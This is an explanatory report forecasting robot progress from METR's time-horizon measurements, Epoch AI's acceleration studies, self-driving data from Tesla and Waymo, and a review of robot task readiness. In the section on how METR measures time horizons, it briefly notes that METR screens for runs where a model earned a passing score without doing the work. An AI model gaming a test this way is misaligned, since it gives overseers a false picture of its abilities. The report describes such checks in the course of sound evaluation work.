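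Forecasters have sometimes expected progress too soon in software and too late in machines, as well as the reverse. Brooks expected progress too soon in conversational agents and too late in rockets, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts in general were as likely to overestimate the wait as to underestimate it. Retrospective studies also tend to miss cases of excessive caution in which a technology arrived without anyone forecasting it. Kott and Perconti could not count such cases because they started from a list of forecasts, and they consider this a serious limitation of their study and of the field.

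There is still reason to expect AI to master tests faster than chores. A computer can check a mathematical answer instantly, so a model can practise on millions of problems. A robot learning to handle real dishes can practise only as fast as it can move, and a person has to clean up when it breaks one.

### Turning a record into a probability

An estimate should start from a base rate and then move with new evidence. The update is easiest to calculate in odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any given year has a 5% chance of being the year robots break through, which is odds of 1 to 19. Then a general-purpose model starts controlling several kinds of robot well. You think this had a 60% chance of happening if a breakthrough is under way and a 10% chance if it isn't. The evidence is six times as likely in a breakthrough year, so you multiply the odds by six. They become 6 to 19, which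 is a probability of 6/25, or 24%.

Strong evidence can therefore raise the estimate almost fivefold and still leave the breakthrough unlikely that year. The result depends heavily on the factor of six. If impressive demonstrations also appear in 30% of the years without a breakthrough, the factor is only two, and the estimate is about 10%.

The estimate depends just as much on the reference class. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of it happening in the next year after n years without it. The table applies the same factor of six to different starting points and assumes that robotics had no breakthrough of this kind through the end of 2025.

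| Reference class | Chance per year before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every year since the first factory robot started work in 1961 | 1.5% | 8% |
| The invented 5% above | 5% | 24% |
| Every year since deep learning transformed computer vision in 2012 | 6.7% | 30% |
| Fields where deep learning has already begun to work (an invented figure) | 20% | 60% |

Two people could therefore agree about what the new models can do and still disagree about whether a breakthrough is likely, because one is thinking about 65 years of robotics and the other about what happened to image recognition. The chance also depends on the length of the period. If the chance is 5% each year, the chance of a breakthrough in 2027 to 2029 is 14% before counting the evidence. If the evidence is equally strong for the whole three years, it raises that to 50%.

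It is easy to count the same evidence twice by accident. If you choose the last row because general-purpose models have started to work on robots, multiplying by six uses that evidence again. Forecasts also differ in how much they count as evidence. An executive who predicts a breakthrough every January would do so whether or not one was coming, so the factor for that prediction is close to one. Wang Xingxing's change of mind after trying GPT-6 Astra is slightly stronger evidence.

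### Does a new method wipe the slate clean?

An optimist can object that most of these failures are out of date. Robots of the 1990s ran on hand-written rules, and the robot models of the early 2020s learned from small collections of demonstrations. If a general-purpose model can now choose a robot's actions, the old failures may be as poor a guide to 2028 as decades of weak image recognition were to the years after 2012.

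Sceptics reply that every earlier wave had a new method too. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop thought that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on machine intelligence in a single summer, a prediction examined in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014). Brooks says a slide from his own 1998 talks on humanoid robots is "pretty much the sales pitch" that humanoid companies use today. A 2016 article claimed that five exponential trends were accelerating robotics, and ten years later Unitree still had not deployed its robots on a large scale.

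This is a good reply to anyone who argues only that things are different now. People also said that in the waves that failed, so hearing it again should hardly change the odds. It is a much weaker reply to measurements. If robots are now succeeding at tasks that no earlier method could do, and are improving faster than they did with any earlier method, then this wave is measurably different.

We also can't tell from the number of failed waves which one will be the last. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks traces the history of neural networks over about sixty years, from the first models of neurons to the deep learning of 2012 and the language models that followed. People declared the approach dead many times along the way. He thinks new research ideas usually take ten to twenty years to produce solid laboratory demonstrations, but that a "gold rush" often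 follows, with major improvements every six months or so. A sceptic in 2010 could have cited a long list of disappointments with neural networks and been badly wrong within a few years.

How much past failures should count against new forecasts depends on what has held robots back. If the main problem was that software couldn't understand an unfamiliar kitchen and decide what to do next, a new method could make much of the old record irrelevant. But a better model doesn't make a gear last longer or build a supply chain for 10,000 parts, and Brooks argues that even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely once it works, and that hardware takes longer. Past failures are therefore a better reason to doubt that millions of humanoids will be at work by 2029 than to doubt that robots will be able to do surprising new things by then.

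## What is the evidence that AI capabilities grow exponentially?

The best-known evidence is a chart from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It plots leading models' time horizons against their release dates. With the horizons on a logarithmic scale, the points fall close to a straight line, which indicates exponential growth. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, an earlier version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues on software tasks. All the tasks are computer work, so the chart is only indirect evidence about robots.

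### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

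Each AI model then attempts the same tasks six times, and a program scores the results. METR also checks for runs in which a model got a passing score without doing the work.

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon.

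METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports an average β of about 0.6 for the original software tasks, which means that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A model with a four-hour horizon would complete about 77% of one-hour tasks, 65% of two-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks. Its success rate would be 80% on tasks of about 48 minutes.

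By the same formula, each time a model's horizon doubles, its odds of success on any given task grow by a factor of 1.8. If the formula is right, exponential growth in the horizon is therefore equivalent to exponential growth in the odds. This is useful for robotics, where researchers usually report success rates on fixed tasks and rarely measure how long those tasks take people.

Finally, METR plots the horizons by release date, keeps only the models that beat every earlier one, and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons. The slope gives the doubling time. The exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear trend or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date. METR rejected an S-curve because growth showed no sign of slowing.

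Despite its name, a "time horizon" measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI system can work by itself. AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

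### Four estimates of the doubling time

METR has revised its estimate of the growth rate several times, mostly towards faster growth.

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | about 3-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | about 7-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | about 17-fold |
| November 2026 | recent public models | 3.6 months | about 10-fold |

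The January figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The revision left the estimated doubling time since 2019 at 196 days but shortened the estimate since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The models were the same, but METR had changed the tasks and, with a smaller effect, the software that runs the tests. These changes lowered the time horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. Since revising the test can shorten the estimated doubling time by a fifth, the difference between 89 days and 3.6 months isn't good evidence that progress slowed during 2026.

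By early 2026, models were also becoming too capable for METR's test to measure reliably. In January, METR's Ajeya Cotra had guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) pointed out that the interval was so wide because few tasks were still hard enough to tell strong models apart. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that METR's chart might soon be obsolete, and in May METR labelled measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

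METR then added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. That is a doubling roughly every four months, so the 3.6-month estimate seems reasonable. The 27-hour figure is also close to Cotra's original guess of 24 hours, although by March Cotra had called that guess much too conservative. This comparison is loose because the old and new tasks are different.

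METR's estimate of the growth rate is more trustworthy than its estimates of the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes sense, because if everyone METR timed was twice as slow as a typical professional, every horizon would be twice too long but the growth rate would be unchanged. The growth rate would be wrong if METR had given its hardest tasks to its best people. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than METR estimates. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

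### Did progress speed up?

Several researchers think the doubling time has shortened. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress on its index of overall ability sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is a more careful test. It uses four metrics: the same index, METR's horizons, a combined score on mathematics benchmarks, and a score on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fits eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and checks how well each predicts the following six months. It then adds the next data point and repeats the process. A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so predicting unseen data is a much harder test.

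Three of the four metrics had accelerated. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's horizons, so on that metric each straight line is an exponential, and the steeper line has a shorter doubling time. Some curves that keep getting steeper predicted the data nearly as well, so the test doesn't show whether the doubling time will shrink again.

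WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suspects that AI companies haven't trained their models for such conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the data could easily have failed to show an acceleration.

Agreement among the three metrics is weaker evidence if they share a flaw. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay, argues that the 2024 acceleration in both Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons might be an artefact of measurement, since no scale of ability has equal steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found an example two months later. Among METR's tasks, those that take a person 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than those that take two minutes. Going from a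 three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Models crossed the easy stretch just when progress seemed to speed up. On METR's revised figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of less than four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025. But the easy stretch can't explain the later climb from one hour to 27 hours, because Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily with task length throughout that range.

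In November 2026, OpenAI published newer evidence that doesn't depend on timing people: the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. This suggests a second acceleration, at least at OpenAI. However, the data cover only one company's models and code, and a given drop in log-perplexity doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in useful work.

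### Mathematics, mouse clicks and video

In July 2025, METR tested whether its software trend was a fluke. It took nine existing benchmarks, estimated how long their tasks would take a person, and used published scores to estimate models' time horizons. For many benchmarks it had only an overall score, so it had to reuse the value of β (how sharply success falls as tasks get longer) from its software tasks, which it concedes can produce large errors.

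The exponential trend was not limited to software. In science questions, competition mathematics and programming, time horizons ranged from about 50 to 200 minutes or more and were doubling every two to six months. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. Tesla's driving software, the only physical example, improved much more slowly.

In computer use, where a model operates ordinary programs and websites as a person would, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning but were growing at a similar rate. The paper on OSWorld, a benchmark where the model sees the screen as an image, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. A model that knows which button to press but misses it is somewhat like a robot that knows which cup to pick up but fails to grasp it. Inaccurate clicks can't fully explain the poor performance,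 because models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read the structure of the page directly.

A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, or nearly two years at four months each, which is consistent with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. If both fields keep doubling at the same rate, computer use will stay about two years behind, with a horizon 50 times shorter. METR had too few examples of fields with short horizons to know whether they usually catch up or stall. A high score on OSWorld would not show whether computer use is catching up, because the benchmark's tasks are too short to test whether a model could handle a day of computer work.

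METR tentatively forecast that even in fields where AI could replace a person for only seconds or minutes, horizons might grow to days or weeks within five years. To grow from one minute to a 40-hour week in that time, a horizon would have to double about 11 times, or once every five and a half months.

For some tasks, a time horizon makes no sense. Models answered questions about hour-long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones, since a longer video doesn't necessarily make the question harder. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it. Robotics could easily have the same problem. Threading a needle takes a person seconds and vacuuming a large room takes half an hour, but vacuuming is far easier for a robot.

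### What keeps the doublings coming

The acceleration that Epoch AI reported coincided with three changes that came within a few months of each other. AI companies relied more on reinforcement learning, used more computing power for each answer, and trained models to write out their reasoning. Because of this overlap, we can't tell from the data how much each change contributed.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the behaviour that scores well more likely. This method works best when a program can do the scoring, as in coding and mathematics, so the acceleration might not extend to work that is hard to grade.

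Growth from scaling up reinforcement learning may slow. A company that uses 1% of its training computation on reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold by moving computation from other training. Once the share reaches half, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total training computation, which depends on how much the company can spend and how quickly chips improve. For this reason, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, predicted that time horizons would grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027 than their pace of about tenfold a year. As of November, they were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

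One possible reason is that AI now does some of the research. METR investigated this inside Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI. The plausible range for the speed-up is 1.3-fold to threefold. Outsiders can't properly check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

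Robotics shares some of these drivers. If a frontier model plans a robot's actions, the robot benefits whenever an AI company trains a better model, and the robot maker doesn't have to pay for the training. AI that writes code can write robot software. More reasoning before each action should help a robot decide what to do, but not with tasks that leave no time to reason, such as catching a falling cup.

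Other drivers of AI progress transfer poorly to robotics. A simulator can supply the many scored attempts that reinforcement learning needs, but simulated dishes have to slip and break like real ones, or the robot will learn the wrong behavior. AI can speed up designing experiments much more than running them. If physical testing takes up half of a robotics project's time and doesn't get faster, even infinitely fast AI researchers could only double the project's speed.

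### From test scores to real work

METR concedes that its evidence is probably biased towards fast progress. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, and reinforcement learning improves performance most easily on tasks like these. METR also thinks researchers may tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. A benchmark on which every model scores zero for five years would attract little interest.

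There is plenty of evidence that tests overstate AI's abilities. According to METR's *Notes*, its researchers found in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI-written changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

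Forecasts depend on whether AI's time horizons in real work are shorter than those on tests by a constant factor or grow at a slower rate, and METR said in 2025 that it didn't know which. If horizons in real work are ten times shorter but also double every 3.6 months, they are only a year behind those on tests. If they double more slowly, the gap widens every month, and the chart becomes less and less reliable as a guide to real work.

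*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap between METR's projected trend and AI's performance on real work is widening. Naam compared projections of the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how well AI does their staff's work. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons for the same models were 41 times longer than Google's internal horizon and 33 times longer than OpenAI's, which Naam puts at about 12 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did.

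This is the most direct evidence against extending the chart to real work, but it has weaknesses. Naam estimated the METR horizons from Epoch AI's index, so part of the 33-fold gap could be conversion error. Four months is also a short time to measure a growth rate. Naam discusses a further objection, that some of the work may have been impossible. If a fifth of employees' requests were impossible, even a perfect model could never exceed 80% success, and its 80% horizon would look very short. That would distort the level more than the trend, unless employees began asking for harder things as the models improved, which people tend to do.

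METR's claims are more modest than the ones Naam attacks. It says an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or freelancer with no background knowledge could do in that time than to a day's work by an experienced employee. Its tasks are also "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model's horizon could be 27 hours in software but only minutes or seconds in other kinds of work.

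A forecast for robots therefore needs both a starting level and a growth rate, and the software trend provides neither. Suppose, for illustration, that at the start of 2027 robots can complete half of the chores in unfamiliar homes that take a person one minute. If this one-minute horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 17 hours by the end of 2029. It would reach 35 minutes at the seven-month doubling time from METR's first paper, and three and a half minutes at the 20-month doubling time that METR estimated for Tesla's driving software.

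## What does self-driving show about progress in the physical world?

A self-driving car is a robot with an unusually simple body. In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo, and few physical tasks have received as much time, money and data from AI companies as driving. METR's 20-month doubling time for Tesla's driving software is also one of the few estimates of how quickly AI improves at a real-world task.

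### Where the 20 months comes from

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software controls the car while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and takes over when necessary. Each takeover is called a disengagement. METR got its data from FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with records from two tracking apps, and used the average distance between disengagements for each version of the software.

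To convert distance into time, METR assumed speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways, and weighted city and highway miles equally. It counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. If a version of FSD averages 100 miles between disengagements, the 50 city miles take 100 minutes and the 50 highway miles take 50, so the mean time between failures is 150 minutes.

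The time horizon is shorter than the mean time between failures. If failures happen at a constant rate and the mean time between them is k, the chance of driving for time t without one is e^(−t/k). This equals one half when t = k ln(2), or about 0.69k, so the version in the example has a time horizon of about 104 minutes.

METR found that the horizon doubled about every 20 months, or grew roughly 50% a year. The assumed speeds and the factor of ln(2) scale every version's horizon equally, so they don't affect the growth rate.

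Drivers can distort this data, however. METR warns that people may use FSD only in conditions they know it can handle. The data will understate progress if drivers try harder roads as the software improves, and overstate it if they learn to tolerate small mistakes. Many disengagements also do not involve an imminent crash.

The bigger problem, according to METR, is that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla. A doubling time for the best AI system in a field should be measured on the leading system, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data. It has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR couldn't tell what the claim meant. The 20-month figure is therefore a rough estimate for one company's product, not a limit on how fast robots can improve.

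### Eleven years or two

A hundredfold gain in reliability takes about 6.6 doublings (2^6.6 ≈ 100). The table shows how long different gains would take at three doubling times from METR: its figure for Tesla, the seven months in its first paper on software tasks, and the 3.6 months it reported for those tasks in November 2026.

| Gain in reliability | Doublings | At 20 months each | At 7 months each | At 3.6 months each |
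|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 5.5 years | 1.9 years | 1 year |
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 11 years | 3.9 years | 2 years |
| 10,000-fold | 13.3 | 22 years | 7.8 years | 4 years |

### The cars that were due by 2021

In the second half of the 2010s, carmakers and technology companies promised driverless cars within a few years. Several of the most famous forecasts were far too optimistic.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
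|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a ride-hailing service in 2021 | Ford launched no such service, and its self-driving partner Argo AI shut down in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis in large cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise postponed the launch, and GM disbanded Cruise in December 2024 |
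| Elon Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020 |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of 2025 | Tesla had 42 registered in all of Texas in June 2026 |

Anyone who made the more modest forecast in 2016 that a driverless taxi would carry the public somewhere in America by 2021 was right. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Executives were wrong because they promised huge fleets, or promised that their own company would have them. After the Phoenix launch, Waymo took five more years to reach its fifth city.

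### Waymo's growth depends on what you count

By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). It operates in 15 US cities, up from five at the end of 2025.

Waymo has grown at very different rates on different measures. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) gives the ride totals for 2024 and 2025 and the weekly figure for February 2026. The California figures come from Hubbard's (2026) analysis of regulatory data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The vehicle counts are outside estimates. Brooks cites the one for August 2025, and *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's estimate for September 2026.

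| Measure | Earlier | Later | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides per year | under 5 million in 2024 | 15 million in 2025 | under 8 months |
| Rides per week | over 400,000 in February 2026 | over 500,000 in November 2026 | about 28 months |
| Rides in California in September | about 1 million in 2025 | 1.5 million in 2026 | about 20 months |
| Vehicles | about 1,800 in August 2025 | about 3,600 in September 2026 | about 13 months |
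| US cities | 5 at the end of 2025 | 15 in October 2026 | about 6 months |

Growth in rides looked exponential up to the end of 2025. Waymo had given just over 20 million rides in total by February 2026, and about three-quarters of them, 15 million, were in 2025. If rides had always tripled every year, the latest year would account for two-thirds of the total, so Waymo's share suggests very fast growth.

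Growth in rides then slowed sharply. If weekly rides had kept tripling every year from February 2026, they would have reached about 900,000 by November. The 28-month doubling time is approximate because Waymo reports round minimums, but the more precise California data also show a slowdown. Rides there were 50% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier but only 8% above their previous peak in April.

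Growth slowed partly because Waymo stopped using freeways in May, after its cars entered construction zones. It began to return to them in late July. Hubbard calculates that weekly rides in California averaged about 288,000 in July and August and rose to 357,000 in September. That rebound makes it hard to tell whether growth is levelling off or just uneven.

The fleet also seems to have grown faster than demand. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in California than in the previous quarter but gave 3% fewer rides. Nearly 48% of those miles had no passenger. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have been preparing to serve new areas, or that cars were badly distributed while the freeways reopened. In either case, better driving software would not have put more passengers in the cars.

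The expansion also needs investors' money. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. A household robot maker without a rich parent company would struggle to spend this much while it waited for customers.

### Tesla, Zoox and China

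Tesla started much later than Waymo and is still far behind. It began a trial in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and opened rides without monitors to the public in January 2026. 刘 (2026) reported in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* that Tesla had only about 20 cars operating without supervision by June. Musk was waiting for a new version of FSD before adding many more. Waymo had 577 cars authorized in Texas at the time.

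The total mileage of Tesla's unsupervised cars then grew quickly, from 380,000 miles by late July to more than a million by September 3, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. Running totals are a misleading way to measure growth because they rise even when daily mileage is flat. These figures imply a doubling time of about a month, but if the fleet kept driving its average for those six weeks, about 14,000 miles a day, the total would take ten weeks to double from one million miles and another 20 weeks to double again.

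Tesla's mileage is also too small to show that the cars are safe. In July, the company's AI chief claimed "zero notable incidents" in the first 380,000 miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By a standard statistical rule, that many miles without an incident show with 95% confidence only that incidents happen less than once every 127,000 miles or so, a third of the distance driven. Human drivers have serious crashes much less often than that.

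Tesla's safety record also shows signs of getting worse. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post critical of the company, used federal reports to argue that crashes had risen faster than miles driven, both for robotaxis and for FSD in customers' cars. City driving grew from 36% to 42% of FSD miles over roughly the same period, so harder roads may explain part of the increase.

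Amazon's Zoox had small free services in Las Vegas and San Francisco at the start of 2026. Waymo's closest rival is probably in China, where Baidu's Apollo Go reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Cheap cars alone don't make such services profitable. Wang Haojun, the finance chief of the Chinese operator Pony.ai, said that charging, insurance, maintenance, parking and remote staff also make up a large share of the cost.

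### Safer than people, but banned from the freeway

Waymo compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Nusca reports that the cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. This is Waymo's own analysis, but moderate errors in the comparison wouldn't erase a gap this large. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the advantage has not shrunk as the service has grown.

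California's data are consistent with this. Waymo reported 201 collisions there in the third quarter, including minor contact, or about six per million miles, down from about ten in the previous quarter. The third-quarter rate was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable data, though one quarter isn't enough to establish a trend.

On November 11, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Nobody was hurt in the construction zone, but Waymo had already tried to fix the same problem after the incidents in May. Waymo responded by pausing all its freeway rides, which it had offered in only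 five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

So a robot can become much more reliable on average and still fail in an unusual situation. Regulators and customers care about both average reliability and these rare failures. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Nusca that people expect these cars to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers.

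Robots that run the same software can also fail together. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a stop sign but sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests came in at once that staff fell behind and stationary cars blocked intersections. Human drivers rarely all get stuck at once for the same reason. If a million household robots ran the same model, a bad update could stop them all.

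### The people behind the empty seat

Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether driverless taxis make money. The California data suggest that remote staff help the cars much less often than people believed. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that people thought it happened every few miles. Waymo reported 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter, about one every 206 miles, or four per 100 rides. The true rate may be higher, because a count of stops could miss help given to moving cars.

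Stops per mile were unchanged from the previous quarter, even though the collision rate fell by about 40%. Two quarters are too few to judge progress, but the difference is a warning that the parts of reliability don't all improve together. Waymo's driving can look superhuman or hopeless depending on whether it is judged by its injury record or by how often it needs help.

Waymo also needs people on the street. Through an app called Honk, it pays them around $20 to do things like close a door that a passenger left open. One worker can serve many cars, so this is cheaper than having a driver in every car. A household robot could use remote helpers too, but paying someone $20 to come over each time it dropped a sock would make doing laundry very expensive.

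### How similar is driving to housework?

A self-driving car must be extremely reliable before it has much value without a driver. Suppose a human has to take over every 100 miles, and the company can't remove the driver until that falls to once every million miles. At Tesla's rate of improvement, that 10,000-fold gain would take 22 years. Now suppose a robot spoils one shirt in ten, and a commercial laundry would buy it if it spoiled one in a hundred. At the same rate of improvement, the robot would be ready in five and a half years.

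The best reason to expect some robots to become useful sooner than self-driving cars did is that their mistakes are less dangerous. A badly folded shirt can go back in the pile, and a robot arm that malfunctions can stop. A car that stops may block an ambulance. Cruise never recovered after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. However, plenty of the work people want from household robots is also dangerous. A robot that carries boiling water or helps an elderly person out of the bath could seriously injure someone if it made a mistake, as a self-driving taxi could.

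In other respects driving is the easier problem. Brooks points out that a car has three main controls, for steering, motor torque and braking, while a humanoid with five-fingered hands has around 80 joints. A car also mostly has to avoid touching things, whereas a household robot has to touch nearly everything it works on. Roads have painted lanes and formal rules, which most kitchens lack.

Driving also has far more data than robotics. At an average of 30 mph, Waymo's 270 million driverless miles would come to about nine million hours, roughly 90 times the 100,000 hours of robot data that ACE Robotics' chairman estimated for the whole industry. That doesn't include the data recorded by Tesla's customers. The data cost carmakers relatively little because people buy cars and drive them anyway, while robot companies usually have to pay people to produce theirs. Even with all that experience,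 Waymo's cars kept driving into construction zones.

Self-driving is better evidence about the gap between a first success and widespread use than about how quickly robots will learn. Obstacles like safety rules, empty cars and the cost of human help would slow the spread of household robots even if their abilities doubled every few months. The 20-month doubling time is much weaker evidence about the pace of learning, because it describes one company's software for one job, as measured by its customers.

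## What could robots do reliably at the start of 2026?

Epoch AI's February 2026 review, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), covers a much wider range of jobs than driving. It makes a good baseline because it came out before general-purpose language models began to control robots well. Rivière and Denain graded robots on 14 tasks, looking at the reliability, speed, cost, and ability to handle new objects and places of the best robot for each task. They left out robots that follow a script or a remote operator.

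### Fourteen tasks, five grades

| Grade | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Robots do the job commercially, and safely and well enough to be worth the money | Picking items of varying weight and fragility; surveying and inspecting underwater |
| Pilot | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Validated in the lab | Robots show most of the necessary abilities fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
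| Significant limits in the lab | Robots show individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Robots show only fragments of the task | Assembling furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots had performed all three navigation tasks outside the lab, but only one of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects and none of the six household tasks.

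The grades depend a lot on how each task is defined. To pass at furniture assembly, a robot had to build a piece it had never trained on, within four times the time a person would need. The closest attempt was a Berkeley robot that held shelf planks in place while a person put in all the screws. To pass at cooking, a robot had to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Nobody had tried that. Cooking would have scored much higher with an easier definition, such as searing meat on a hotplate, which a robot called Zippy already did for a chef with two Michelin stars.

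### Almost perfect at one job

Among robots that handle objects, those that pick and move goods in warehouses had the best record. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, takes items from storage and stows them at close to human speed, adjusting its grip for anything from a book to a bag of Skittles. It works in an area closed to people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right place.

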